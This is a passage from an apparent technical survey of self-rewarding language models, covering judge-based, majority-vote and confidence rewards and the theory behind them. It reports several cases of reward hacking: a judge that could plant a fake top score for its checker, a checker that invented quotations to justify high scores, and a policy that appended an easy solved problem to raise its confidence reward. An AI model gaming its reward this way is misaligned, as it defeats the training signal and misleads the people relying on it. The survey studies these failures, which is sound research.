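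The evidence that a better judge caused these gains is weaker. After four rounds, the judge agreed with people no more often than before the loop began. With only 190 test prompts, a difference of a few points may be noise, but nothing suggests lasting progress. The team attributes the decline to the difference between human responses and the model's own. On pairs of the model's own responses, agreement with GPT-4 rose from 51.5% after training on the judging examples to 57.4%, while plain self-rewarding ended at 53.0%. But GPT-4 is also the evaluator in AlpacaEval, so part of the gain may reflect GPT-4's preferences. The two methods' win rates were only 0.6 points apart after the third round. Most of the four-point gap appeared in the last round, when neither loop trained its judge.

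The team stopped training the judge so early because the meta-judge, which nobody checked, had biases of its own. At first it chose the judgement with the higher score in 63% of cases, but after one round of training it did so in 98%. When two judgements gave the same score, it chose the first one 88% of the time, up from 48%. The judge learned from these choices, and the average score it gave to a fixed set of responses rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good responses from better ones.

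Ou and colleagues later reran Meta-Rewarding on Qwen3-8B without the initial judging examples. The length-controlled win rate rose from 52.37% to 54.73% in the first round but fell back to 52.45% by the fourth. Omitting those examples may have weakened the method, but the rerun suggests that its gains depend on a judge prepared with human help.

### Giving the judge an easier task

Scoring a long mathematical solution out of five is difficult even for a strong model. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o's scores for whole solutions agreed with human evaluations only 32% of the time. When GPT-4o compared two candidates for a single reasoning step, its judgements agreed with human evaluations 88% of the time.

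Their method therefore judges one step at a time. The model proposes six candidates for the next step and compares them in pairs. The candidate with the most wins joins the solution and forms a preference pair with the candidate that has the fewest. If all six tie, the program discards the previous step and tries again. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, with each step conditioned on the problem and the steps before it.

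Over three rounds of self-reward, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 51.3% to 55.7% for a 7B model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for a 72B model. Ordinary self-rewarding raised the smaller model's average from 51.9% to 53.1% but lowered the larger model's from 57.1% to 55.8%. The averages overstate the method's benefit because they give two small contests the same weight as large benchmarks. For the 72B model, solving three more problems on AIME 2024 and five more on AMC 2023 accounts for about four-fifths of the gain. The 7B model's improvement on the larger MATH benchmark, from 69.5% to 73.3%, is better evidence.

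The judge's accuracy barely changed during the self-reward loop. On 500 test comparisons, the 7B model scored 92.8% before the first round and 92.2% after the last, and the 72B model scored 95.6% at both points. The big improvement came earlier, from 57.2% for the 7B model and 73.4% for the 72B model, when the team fine-tuned them on about 4,200 judging examples. The models learned to judge from outside models, since OpenAI's o1 wrote those examples and a separate reward model trained on PRM800k, a public dataset of labelled reasoning steps, helped to select them.

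Giving the judge responses that differ more also makes its task easier. This doesn't improve the judge, but it makes the judge's errors matter less. The temporal method of Wang and colleagues does this by adding responses from other models. In an ablation, which removes one component at a time, rejected responses from the initial model contributed more than chosen responses from a more advanced model.

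### Rewarding consistency

Another group of methods treats a judgement as more trustworthy when it agrees with the model's other judgements. A model trained with DPO contains two rewards. One is the verdict it writes when prompted as a judge, and the other is the implicit reward from the DPO derivation, which is higher for responses that training has made more likely. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the original loop on Mistral-7B and found that the two rewards preferred different responses in about half of all pairs, which is as often as two random choices would differ.

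Zhou's team added a loss that pulls the two preference probabilities together when at least one of them is confident, with a probability above 0.7. The loss also penalises uncertainty, because otherwise the two could match by both settling at 50%. At each step, DPO trains only on the pairs that both rewards rank the same way. Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. The ordinary loop began and ended at 10.7%, and using a strong external reward model raised the rate to only 15.9%.

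In the same comparison, ordinary self-rewarding raised the raw win rate of the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B from 16.1% to 28.4%, but responses grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters and the length-controlled win rate hardly moved, from 23.5% to 24.0%. Consistency training raised the length-controlled rate from 22.1% to 35.0%. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the written judgements from the ordinary loop were right about 50% of the time for the weaker Mistral model, no better than chance. Where the two rewards agreed on a pair, they were right more often than either reward alone.

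*CREAM* (2024) adds regularisation that discourages the model from changing its preferences between iterations. In a test on Llama-3, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 78.4% to 81.7% over two rounds with CREAM, but fell to 77.5% with a plain self-rewarding loop. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 83.4% with CREAM, but fell to 76.3% with a loop that relied on written judgements.

*SERL* explicitly rewards the judge for consistency. For each prompt, Qwen3-8B writes four responses and compares each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order. A response's reward is its win rate across these comparisons. Each judgement also gets a reward: +1 if its winner ranks above its loser overall, −1 if it ranks below, and 0 if they tie. A GRPO-style update then trains the model on responses and judgements together. To control length, *SERL* counts a comparison only if the two responses differ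 in length by less than about 20%, and it gives shorter winners more credit.

After a few dozen training steps, the length-controlled win rate rose from 52.37% to 59.90%, while responses became slightly shorter. Ou and colleagues obtained 54.50% without the judge's reward and 54.01% without order swapping, so both appear to matter. The 1.7B version of the model improved less, from 31.61% to 34.40%.

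The judge's average reward rose from 0.45 to about 0.6, so roughly 80% of its judgements matched the overall ranking. The paper calls this accuracy, but the ranking comes from the same judgements, so the figure measures only whether the judge is consistent. A judge that always preferred the more flattering response would receive a perfect reward. Consistency training can remove random error, which is valuable in a model that is mostly right, but it doesn't protect against a bias that the judge applies every time.

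### How a shared answer format inflates the reward

*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop that trains only the judge. The judge reads a response and a list of criteria, then reasons about each criterion and answers YES or NO. A copy of the same model, called the *checker*, reads the judge's full reasoning and assesses whether the judge decided each criterion correctly. The checker's assessment is the reward, and the judge learns by comparing eight attempts at the same task. The checker receives the judge's new weights after every training step.

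In the simplest design, the checker also answers YES or NO for each criterion, and the reward is the share of YES answers. Between steps 10 and 100, this reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, but the judge's accuracy stayed at 0.73. The share of criteria the judge marked YES rose from 0.730 to 0.791.

Liu's team describes the cause with a simple equation for the checker's score,

$$S = aU + bB + \varepsilon,$$

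where $U$ is the true quality of the judge's reasoning, $B$ is the model's general tendency to write YES, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ say how strongly each affects the score. Judge and checker share their weights, so an update that makes YES more likely in the judge's answers also makes it more likely in the checker's. The reward then rises through $B$ while $U$ stands still. This differs from ordinary reward hacking against a frozen reward model, because the update changes the policy and the reward together.

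To remedy this, the team had the checker write one overall score from 0 to 4 instead. A greater readiness to write YES does not directly raise this score. Over the same 90 steps, the reward rose from 0.484 to 0.656 and accuracy from 0.724 to 0.787, while the share of YES answers stayed near 0.70. The team doesn't claim that $b$ is now zero, and other shortcuts may remain. A program also has to reject any evaluation that contains the marker for the checker's final score, because the judge could otherwise insert a fake top score into the text the checker reads.

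Separate formats did not make the improvement last. On 100 prompts with human-verified labels, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on difficult criteria rose from 60.8% to 73.7% by step 130 and to 75.9% by step 200. The share of the checker's scores that matched the correct score rose from 21.5% to 48.2% by step 130 but then fell to 36.0%. Late in training, the checker gave even mediocre evaluations a 3 or 4, which left little difference between attempts for the judge to learn from, and it sometimes invented quotations to justify a high score.

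Other tests showed that continued training did harm that was not visible in the judge's accuracy on the difficult criteria. Accuracy on the full list of criteria for the same prompts rose from 92.1% to 95.3% at step 130, then fell to 89.7% by the end. On HealthBench, it rose from 82.5% to 85.9%, then fell to 82.9%. The judge's correlation with human ratings of summaries rose from 0.422 to 0.441, then fell to 0.345.

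To decide when to stop, Liu and colleagues combine the judge's accuracy $A$ with the checker's average error $e$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$V = \frac{A + 2(1-e)}{3}.$$

The checker's error counts double because training depends on the difference between two scores, and both may be wrong. At step 130, $A$ was 0.737 and the checker missed by 1.03 points out of 4, so $e$ was about 0.26 and $V$ about 0.74. By step 200, the error had grown to 0.33 and $V$ had fallen to about 0.70, even though accuracy was higher. The 100 labelled prompts never enter the reward, but they are used to choose when to stop training, so people still supply a small but important part of the signal.

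Two other models improved less on the difficult criteria. At their best checkpoints, Gemma-4-E4B had risen from 55.9% to 61.1% and Qwen3.6-27B from 73.1% to 77.0%. With a frozen checker, Qwen3.5-9B reached only 62.7% at its best checkpoint, so on this task the judge could not learn much unless the checker changed with it.

The trained judge also produced better training data. Training Qwen3.6-27B with DPO on preference pairs from the original 9B judge lowered its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 80.9% to 79.0%. Using pairs from the trained judge instead raised it from 80.9% to 81.5%. The judge was a separate, smaller model, so the result supports training judges more than having a model grade itself.

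## Can agreement or confidence replace an explicit judgement?

A written verdict helps only if the model can judge answers and not just produce them. Votes among samples and measures of confidence need no verdict, because a program computes them from the model's own attempts at the question. Both rely on the model's favoured answers being right more often than its other answers. They mainly *sharpen* the policy, moving probability towards responses it already favoured.

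### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the standard agreement method, test-time reinforcement learning, in April of that year. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the questions that will later test it, but without their answers. Each update has four steps:

1. The policy writes 64 responses to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the *pseudo-label*, an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it. The winner doesn't need more than half of the votes.
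3. The program keeps 32 of the responses. Those that match the pseudo-label receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0.
4. GRPO updates the policy, which then supplies the votes for the next round.

Suppose a smaller run draws eight responses, with the answers 42, 42, 42, 36, 36, 40, 48 and 54. The pseudo-label is 42, the most common answer, so the three matching rollouts get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0. GRPO converts these rewards to advantages of about +1.29 and −0.77. If 42 is correct, all eight rewards are right. If 36 is correct, the update reinforces an error. If the answer is 30, which no rollout gave, the three rewards of 1 are wrong, but the five zeros are right.

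Zuo and colleagues call this last effect a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why the method works on hard questions. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on the AIME 2024 contest, only 37% of its pseudo-labels were correct, yet 92% of its rewards were, because its wrong answers were so scattered that most did not match the wrong label. However, the 92% overstates the quality of the signal. When every rollout is wrong, an answer key gives all eight a zero and GRPO gets no training signal, whereas the vote in the example still pushes the policy towards 42.

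Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved much in mathematics, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, from 35.6% to 68.1% on problems from the AMC, an easier school contest, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on the science questions of GPQA fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama-3.1-8B improved less, from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500.

On the AMC problems, the accuracy of the initial votes did not set a ceiling, because the votes improved along with the policy. Single responses from the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5-Math ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority vote. On MATH-500, Zuo and colleagues found that the 7B model did almost as well as when it trained on the true answers to the same questions. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on the others, so the model did more than memorise its own votes. The gains depended on what the model could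 already do. The 1.5B model gained 45.4 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 16.8 on the hardest.

### Softer votes

A majority-vote reward gives zero to an answer that narrowly loses the vote. A softer version rewards each rollout with the share of rollouts that gave the same answer. In the example, 42 gets 3/8, 36 gets 2/8 and each remaining answer gets 1/8. GRPO converts these rewards into advantages of about +1.15, 0 and −1.15, so the update no longer makes the runner-up less likely.

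Entropy-minimized policy optimization (EMPO), which Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) presented in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, extends this reward to answers that differ in wording. A set of text-matching rules or a small language model groups responses with the same meaning into clusters. With $G$ responses, of which $|c|$ fall in cluster $c$, each response in that cluster earns

$$r = p(c) = \frac{|c|}{G}.$$

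The *semantic entropy*, $H = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$, measures how widely the responses are spread across the clusters, and is zero when every response means the same thing. EMPO skips questions with very high entropy, where the most common answer is unreliable, and those with very low entropy, where more training risks overconfidence.

EMPO's training problems were separate from its test problems. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on mathematics benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, or from 33.7% to 51.6% in the conference version of *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 32.1% to 50.1%. The method had some outside help on these general questions, because the team tried to remove hard ones by dropping those to which a 70B Llama model gave long responses.

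Co-Reward holds a second vote on a rephrased version of the question. In the formula that He and colleagues give, a rollout with final answer $a$ earns

$$r = \mathbb{1}[a = m(x)] + \mathbb{1}[a = m(x')],$$

where $m(x)$ is the most common answer to the original question, $m(x')$ the most common answer to the rephrased one, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An answer that depends on a quirk of wording is less likely to win both votes. A misconception that survives rephrasing still earns the full 2 points.

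### Four measures of confidence

At each position in a response, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Let $p_t(v)$ be the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, given the prompt and the text so far. The response consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, and $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives each of them probability $1/V$. The main confidence rewards are:

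| Reward | Formula | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U \,\Vert\, p_t)$ | Intuitor |
| Negative token-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$ | RENT, EM-RL |
| Sequence log-probability | $\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | EM-RL |
| Raw probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | RLSC |

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) built Intuitor on self-certainty and named the wider approach reinforcement learning from internal feedback (RLIF). The self-certainty at one position is $-\frac{1}{V}\sum_v \log(V p_t(v))$. It is zero when the model assigns all tokens equal probability and grows as the distribution moves away from uniform. Apart from a constant, negative entropy is the same divergence with its arguments swapped, $\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\Vert\, U)$.

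Rewarding self-certainty, as Intuitor does, instead of low entropy can change which response scores higher. Suppose a model with a four-token vocabulary gives 85% to one token and 5% to each of the others at one position, and at another gives 49% to each of two tokens and 1% to each of the other two. Entropy is 0.59 in the first case and 0.79 in the second, so a reward for low entropy is higher in the first. Self-certainty is 0.90 in the first case and 1.27 in the second, so Intuitor's reward is higher in the second. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it can rise a lot when the model gives unlikely tokens even less probability, even if the likely tokens remain about equally probable.

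Sequence log-probability depends only on the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Yang and colleagues write it as a sum, as in the table, while He and colleagues divide that sum by the response's length. Dividing by length can change which response scores higher. For example, a response of 100 tokens with probability 0.90 each has a sum of −10.5, and one of 200 tokens with probability 0.93 each has a sum of −14.5, so the sum favours the shorter response even though the longer one has the higher average.

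Raw probability is the exponential of that sum. Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, derived it from voting. The chance that two independent samples are identical is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^2$, which equals the average of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the model's own responses. Raising that average makes the model repeat itself more often. The measure counts only word-for-word repetition, whereas a vote also counts differently worded responses that reach the same answer.

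Raw probabilities are also extremely small. A response of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a probability of about $7 \times 10^{-12}$. Li and colleagues report better training when they add a constant such as 0.1 to each response's weight. The probabilities of long responses are negligible next to that constant, so these responses all receive nearly equal weight. Confidence therefore probably had little effect in this variant.

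### How well confidence works

In May 2025, Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, separately with each of three rewards. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In CRUXEval-O, the model predicts a program's output.

| Test | Untrained | Answer key | Vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| MATH500 | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
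| LiveCodeBench | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval-O | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 37.7 | 40.3 | 39.8 | 37.9 |

On mathematics, the model trained on the vote scored nearly as well as the one trained on the answer key, and the model trained on self-certainty scored slightly lower. On code, which was absent from training, the self-certainty model did much better than either. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to self-certainty rewarding the whole response rather than only the final answer. The self-certainty model wrote longer responses and often reasoned in prose before writing code.

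The Intuitor model made its gains in mathematics within ten updates, when it scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, slightly above its final results. The team had to compute the reward with the current policy. When they used a frozen copy instead, the policy learned to append an easy, already solved problem to its answers, which raised the reward but ruined accuracy.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the entropy reward, which it calls RENT, mostly by training models on the test questions without the answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME 2024. Rewarding only correct formatting raised the scores to 77.4% and 15.6%, so better formatting explains only part of the improvement. Across five benchmarks, RENT averaged 57.7%, compared with 55.9% for TTRL, 55.5% for Intuitor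 and 52.8% for random rewards. RENT's lead over TTRL comes from the thirty AIME problems. Without them, RENT averages 65.4% and TTRL 65.6%.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a 7B Qwen model trained with EM-RL matched or beat one trained with GRPO on 60,000 labelled examples. RLSC raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 51.4% to 72.6% after 10 or 20 updates on AIME questions, though Li and colleagues note that, before this training, the model often failed to function properly in their evaluation. When a starting score is low for this reason, training can raise it a lot without improving reasoning much.

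### What each kind of reward needs

Voting needs final answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it does not work for long explanations, as Prabhudesai and colleagues point out. Questions with several right answers cause a different problem, which *MS-TTRL* (2026) addresses. A model asked for two primes that add up to 30 may answer 7 and 23, 11 and 19, or 13 and 17. Voting rewards one pair and penalises the others, so the policy loses correct solutions. Voting also uses many samples, with 64 per question in TTRL compared with seven in Intuitor.

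Confidence rewards apply to any text and can separate two responses that give the same answer. They require token probabilities, so they cannot be used with a service that returns only text. Sequence log-probability and raw probability need only the probabilities of the tokens in the response, while entropy and self-certainty need the full distribution at every position. He and colleagues found that confidence must track correctness for the reward to work, and according to Yang and colleagues, the model must also already give good solutions a useful amount of probability. An essay can continue well in many ways, so a confident continuation is not necessarily a better one.

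### Better uses of a vote in 2026

More samples do not always make a majority vote more accurate. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the error that arises when the model's most probable answer is wrong from the error that arises when a limited sample misidentifies that answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote among eight samples picks the right answer about 71% of the time, and a vote among 64 does so about 95% of the time. If the percentages are reversed, the 64-sample vote is wrong about 95% of the time.

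Without outside information, training generally cannot detect when the answer a model gives most often is wrong, so the team focuses on sampling error and makes smaller updates where the vote is less reliable. Their method matched or beat the strongest TTRL baseline in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) instead requires a strong consensus before treating an answer as right, and adds negative labels for answers that are probably wrong.

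Unsupervised on-policy self-distillation (U-OPSD), which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented in *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision*, gets more information from each vote. It builds on OPSD, in which one model plays both teacher and student. The teacher sees the correct solution, the student sees only the problem, and training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. U-OPSD replaces the correct solution with one that the model wrote itself:

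1. The model writes eight responses and votes on the answer. It skips the question if the winner has less than half of the votes or if nobody disagrees.
2. The longest response that agrees with the vote becomes the pseudo-solution $y^+$.
3. A frozen copy of the initial model reads the problem and $y^+$, then predicts each next token along a response $y^-$ that disagreed with the vote.
4. Training reduces $\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y^+, y^-_{<t}) \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^-_{<t})\big)$, the total difference between the two models' predictions.

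TTRL would give all of $y^-$ a single reward of 0. U-OPSD has a target for every token, so it can correct a response at the point where it goes wrong. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3 models, with and without the "thinking" mode in which they reason at length.

| Method | Uses correct answers | 4B | 8B | 4B, thinking | 8B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
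| Untrained | – | 40.96 | 43.57 | 74.85 | 76.09 |
| GRPO | yes | 45.86 | 45.43 | 76.35 | 76.92 |
| OPSD | yes | 46.29 | 52.04 | 76.20 | 77.97 |
| TTRL | no | 41.77 | 43.54 | 75.76 | 76.95 |
| RENT | no | 42.45 | 42.97 | 75.65 | 77.16 |
| Intuitor | no | 41.98 | 43.52 | 76.07 | 76.64 |
| U-OPSD | no | 49.49 | 54.31 | 77.05 | 77.99 |

U-OPSD matched or beat both methods that used correct answers. But its lead over OPSD is small, and the team ran each experiment only once and reported whichever of several checkpoints scored best on the tests. With thinking mode off, its lead of 7 to 11 points over the other methods that didn't use correct answers is much harder to attribute to chance. The reasoning in the pseudo-solution was essential. When the teacher was given only the winning answer, the 8B model did worse after training than before.

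TTRL, one of the older methods in this table, added less than one point outside thinking mode, compared with an average of almost 24 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the original TTRL paper. The models here were newer, trained on problems separate from the tests, and used eight responses per vote instead of 64, so TTRL's large gains do not carry over to every setting.

U-OPSD's votes were fairly accurate to begin with. In a check on 64 training problems, 94% produced a pseudo-label, and 86.7% of those labels were correct. When Li and colleagues raised the required share of votes from 50% to 90%, the 8B model's average fell from 57.10% to 44.40%, probably because the stricter rule left too few disagreeing responses to learn from.

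## Why can a model learn anything from its own verdicts?

Models have improved by training on their own votes, confidence measures and written grades, without anyone supplying the right answers. This is surprising because the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, implies that a model cannot gain information about the world by reworking its own output. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual explanation, that models contain "hidden knowledge" that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. On this view, self-training adds no facts but saves computation, because the trained model writes in one attempt what the original model could find only by writing many responses and choosing among them.

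A model may have hidden knowledge, either in its ability to recognise good responses that it rarely writes or in the probabilities it already assigns to responses. Most explanations of self-reward start from one of these two possibilities.

### Judging can be easier than answering

Solving a sudoku takes search, but checking a finished grid only takes a look at each row, column and box. A model that judges better than it answers can discard its worse responses and train on the rest. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this advantage as the *generation-verification gap*:

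$$\mathrm{gap} = J(\pi_{\mathrm{judged}}) - J(\pi).$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the average quality of the policy's responses, such as the share that are correct, and $\pi_{\mathrm{judged}}$ is the distribution of those responses reweighted by the judge's scores. The simplest reweighting discards every response the judge marks wrong.

Suppose 40 of 100 responses are right, and the judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The judge then keeps 32 right and 18 wrong responses, so the share that are right rises 24 points, from 40% to 64%. A judge that accepted 80% of both kinds would leave the share at 40%.

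Song's team measured the gap in pretrained Qwen, Llama and Yi models, with 128 responses to each question. The smallest models had no positive gap on mathematics problems with nearly every way of judging, although they solved some of the problems. With the more stable judging methods, larger models closed a greater share of the distance to a perfect score. Qwen2-7B solved 2.1% of small sudoku puzzles and gained nothing from judging its own grids. For the 72B version, filtering raised the share of correct grids from 8.8% to 25.8%. So even when a task is easy to check in principle, a model must be able to do the checking to benefit from its own verdicts.

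*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found a similar threshold in Gemma 3 models trained on their own preference pairs for logic puzzles. The 1B model's accuracy barely rose, from 7.8% to 8.4%, while the 4B model's rose by a relative 31.2%. The paper suggests that a model needs to solve about 30% of these puzzles before the signal in its verdicts outweighs the noise, though three model sizes are limited evidence for where the threshold lies.

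Experiments by He and colleagues used such verdicts as a training reward on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Written verdicts worked much better than a confidence reward. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two judging prompts. The pretrained version improved with only one of them, so its success depended on the prompt's wording.

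Models have less to gain from judging their own answers to factual questions, because checking who wrote a book uses the same memory as naming the author. Song and colleagues found gaps below one point on Natural Questions for Qwen2 models from 0.5B to 72B, even though the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and further training on unrelated facts harmed their ability to produce the fact more than their ability to confirm it. GPT-5.4 was also better at confirming than producing basketball scores from around 2013. It produced the right score half the time, but accepted the right score in 80% of cases and rejected a wrong one in 88%.

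The two findings are compatible. In Davidson and colleagues' experiments, the gap appears while a model has seen a fact too rarely to recall it, and usually closes with more exposure. The researchers also supplied the wrong answers in their tests, whereas Song's team had models judge their own answers, and a model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to reject. Davidson's team also found that after they trained a model on a changed fact, it gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct, which is another problem for a model that judges itself.

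The gap also shrinks as a model trains on the answers it has approved. When Song's team repeated the filtering and training on grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models from 7B to 72B. The chance that at least one of many sampled answers was correct also fell, which suggests that the judge had been discarding rare but correct answers. The 7B and 14B models improved more in the first round than their gap could explain, because training also taught them to write answers in the required format.

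### Sharpening what the model already favours

Huang and colleagues argue that the hidden knowledge is in the model's probabilities. They define sharpening as training that moves the policy towards the responses with the highest self-reward. They analyse the simplest case, where the reward is the log-probability of the whole response under the initial model.

A model can need training to produce its own most probable response because it writes one token at a time. Suppose a two-token answer begins with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4. After A, three continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has probability 0.2. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9, which gives that answer a probability of 0.36. A model that always takes the most likely next token starts with A and misses its most probable answer. Finding the most probable response is NP-hard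 in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model, but computing the probability of a given response is easy. Probability can therefore serve as a judge, just as a finished sudoku is easy to check even if it was hard to solve.

To test whether probable responses are also good ones, Huang's team sampled 50 responses to each question and kept the most probable one. This beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task they tried, but beat always choosing the most likely next token for only some. It failed when the model was weak, or when the most probable responses were short and skipped the reasoning.

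The team then fine-tuned models on the selected responses, so that the model would no longer need 50 attempts. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose, in relative terms, by 19.2% on MATH, 12.5% on a logic test and 1.8% on GSM8K, compared with the original model choosing its most likely token at each step. These figures come from the best checkpoint in each run, so they somewhat overstate the method's benefit.

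Sharpening by sampling requires the favoured response to turn up in the samples. Huang et al. measure this with the *coverage coefficient*,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial model and $y^*(x)$ its most probable response to prompt $x$. If that response has probability 1/50 on every prompt, $C$ is 50 and the model needs about 50 samples to produce it once. The team proved that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to $C$. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can avoid this cost for some classes of model.

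The strict version of this condition can't realistically be met for long reasoning. Even if a model is confident in each token, a 500-token response can be so improbable as a whole that it would take more than a hundred billion samples to appear once. Huang and colleagues relax the condition to accept responses that are nearly the most probable. Majority voting avoids the problem more simply by grouping responses with the same final answer, whose total probability can easily be 40%.

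### What repeated votes do to one question

He and colleagues worked out what majority-vote training, as in TTRL, does to a single question. Their derivation starts from the same formula as DPO's, in which the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Responses with the majority answer have $r = 1$, so their probabilities grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling. All other responses have $r = 0$ and a factor of 1. If the majority answer has a total share $p$ before the update, its share afterwards is

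$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.72 when $\beta = 1$. The table tracks the shares of a majority answer that starts at 0.40 and a runner-up that starts at 0.35.

| Full updates | Majority answer | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
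| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is right. If the majority answer is correct, the model's accuracy on the question rises from 40% to 93%, but if the runner-up is correct, it falls from 35% to 4%.

He et al. prove that the majority answer's share of the model's outputs converges to 1 under two assumptions. The same answer must win every vote, which becomes more likely with more rollouts, and every update must raise that answer's share by a meaningful amount. The limiting policy gives only the initial majority answer, but it keeps the original proportions among the different ways of reaching it. The other answers' combined share shrinks geometrically, by a factor approaching $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round if every update is complete. Real training takes a small gradient step each round, so it converges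 more slowly.

This derivation uses the current policy as the reference, so the reference changes after every update. If the reference were fixed at the initial model, as in the usual KL penalty, the best policy for the example would have a share of 0.64, and further training would not push the share higher.

He et al. checked the prediction on four problems from MATH-500, training on each alone with 1,024 rollouts per step. Each problem's majority answer stayed the same throughout, and its share rose from 7–15% at the first step to at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

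Another experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, with a reward for confidence instead of votes. When the model always chose the most likely token, training corrected its answer on only two problems and made a correct answer wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already gave, right or wrong.

Self-reward can do more than entrench a model's first guesses, because training on a wrong answer to one question can help with another. In a further experiment, He's team trained the model on six problems, one at a time, for which the highest-rewarded response was usually wrong, and tested it on two others. Its answers to both went from wrong to right. The test was favourable, because these two problems were the ones that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so its confidence already pointed towards the correct answers.

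A larger experiment with majority votes supports the same conclusion. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was correct, but accuracy on two separate mathematics contests had improved.

### Why wrong votes can still help

The theorem treats each question as if it had its own policy, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Wilson, Huang and Huang argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) that these shared weights explain the gains from wrong labels. Each training step combines the gradients from a batch of questions into one weight update. In batches of 64 to 128, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question's own gradient, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch.

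In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 of the 256 questions had a wrong majority answer as their label. The team estimated that the combined update still raised expected accuracy on 82% of those 76. The wrong labels did little damage because most of the update's effect on each question came from other questions with correct labels.

Whether wrong labels cancel depends on whether their errors point in a common direction. For $B$ gradients $v_1, \dots, v_B$ of length 1 with an average pairwise cosine of $\rho$, the length of the sum is given by

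$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\|^2 = B\,\big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big).$$

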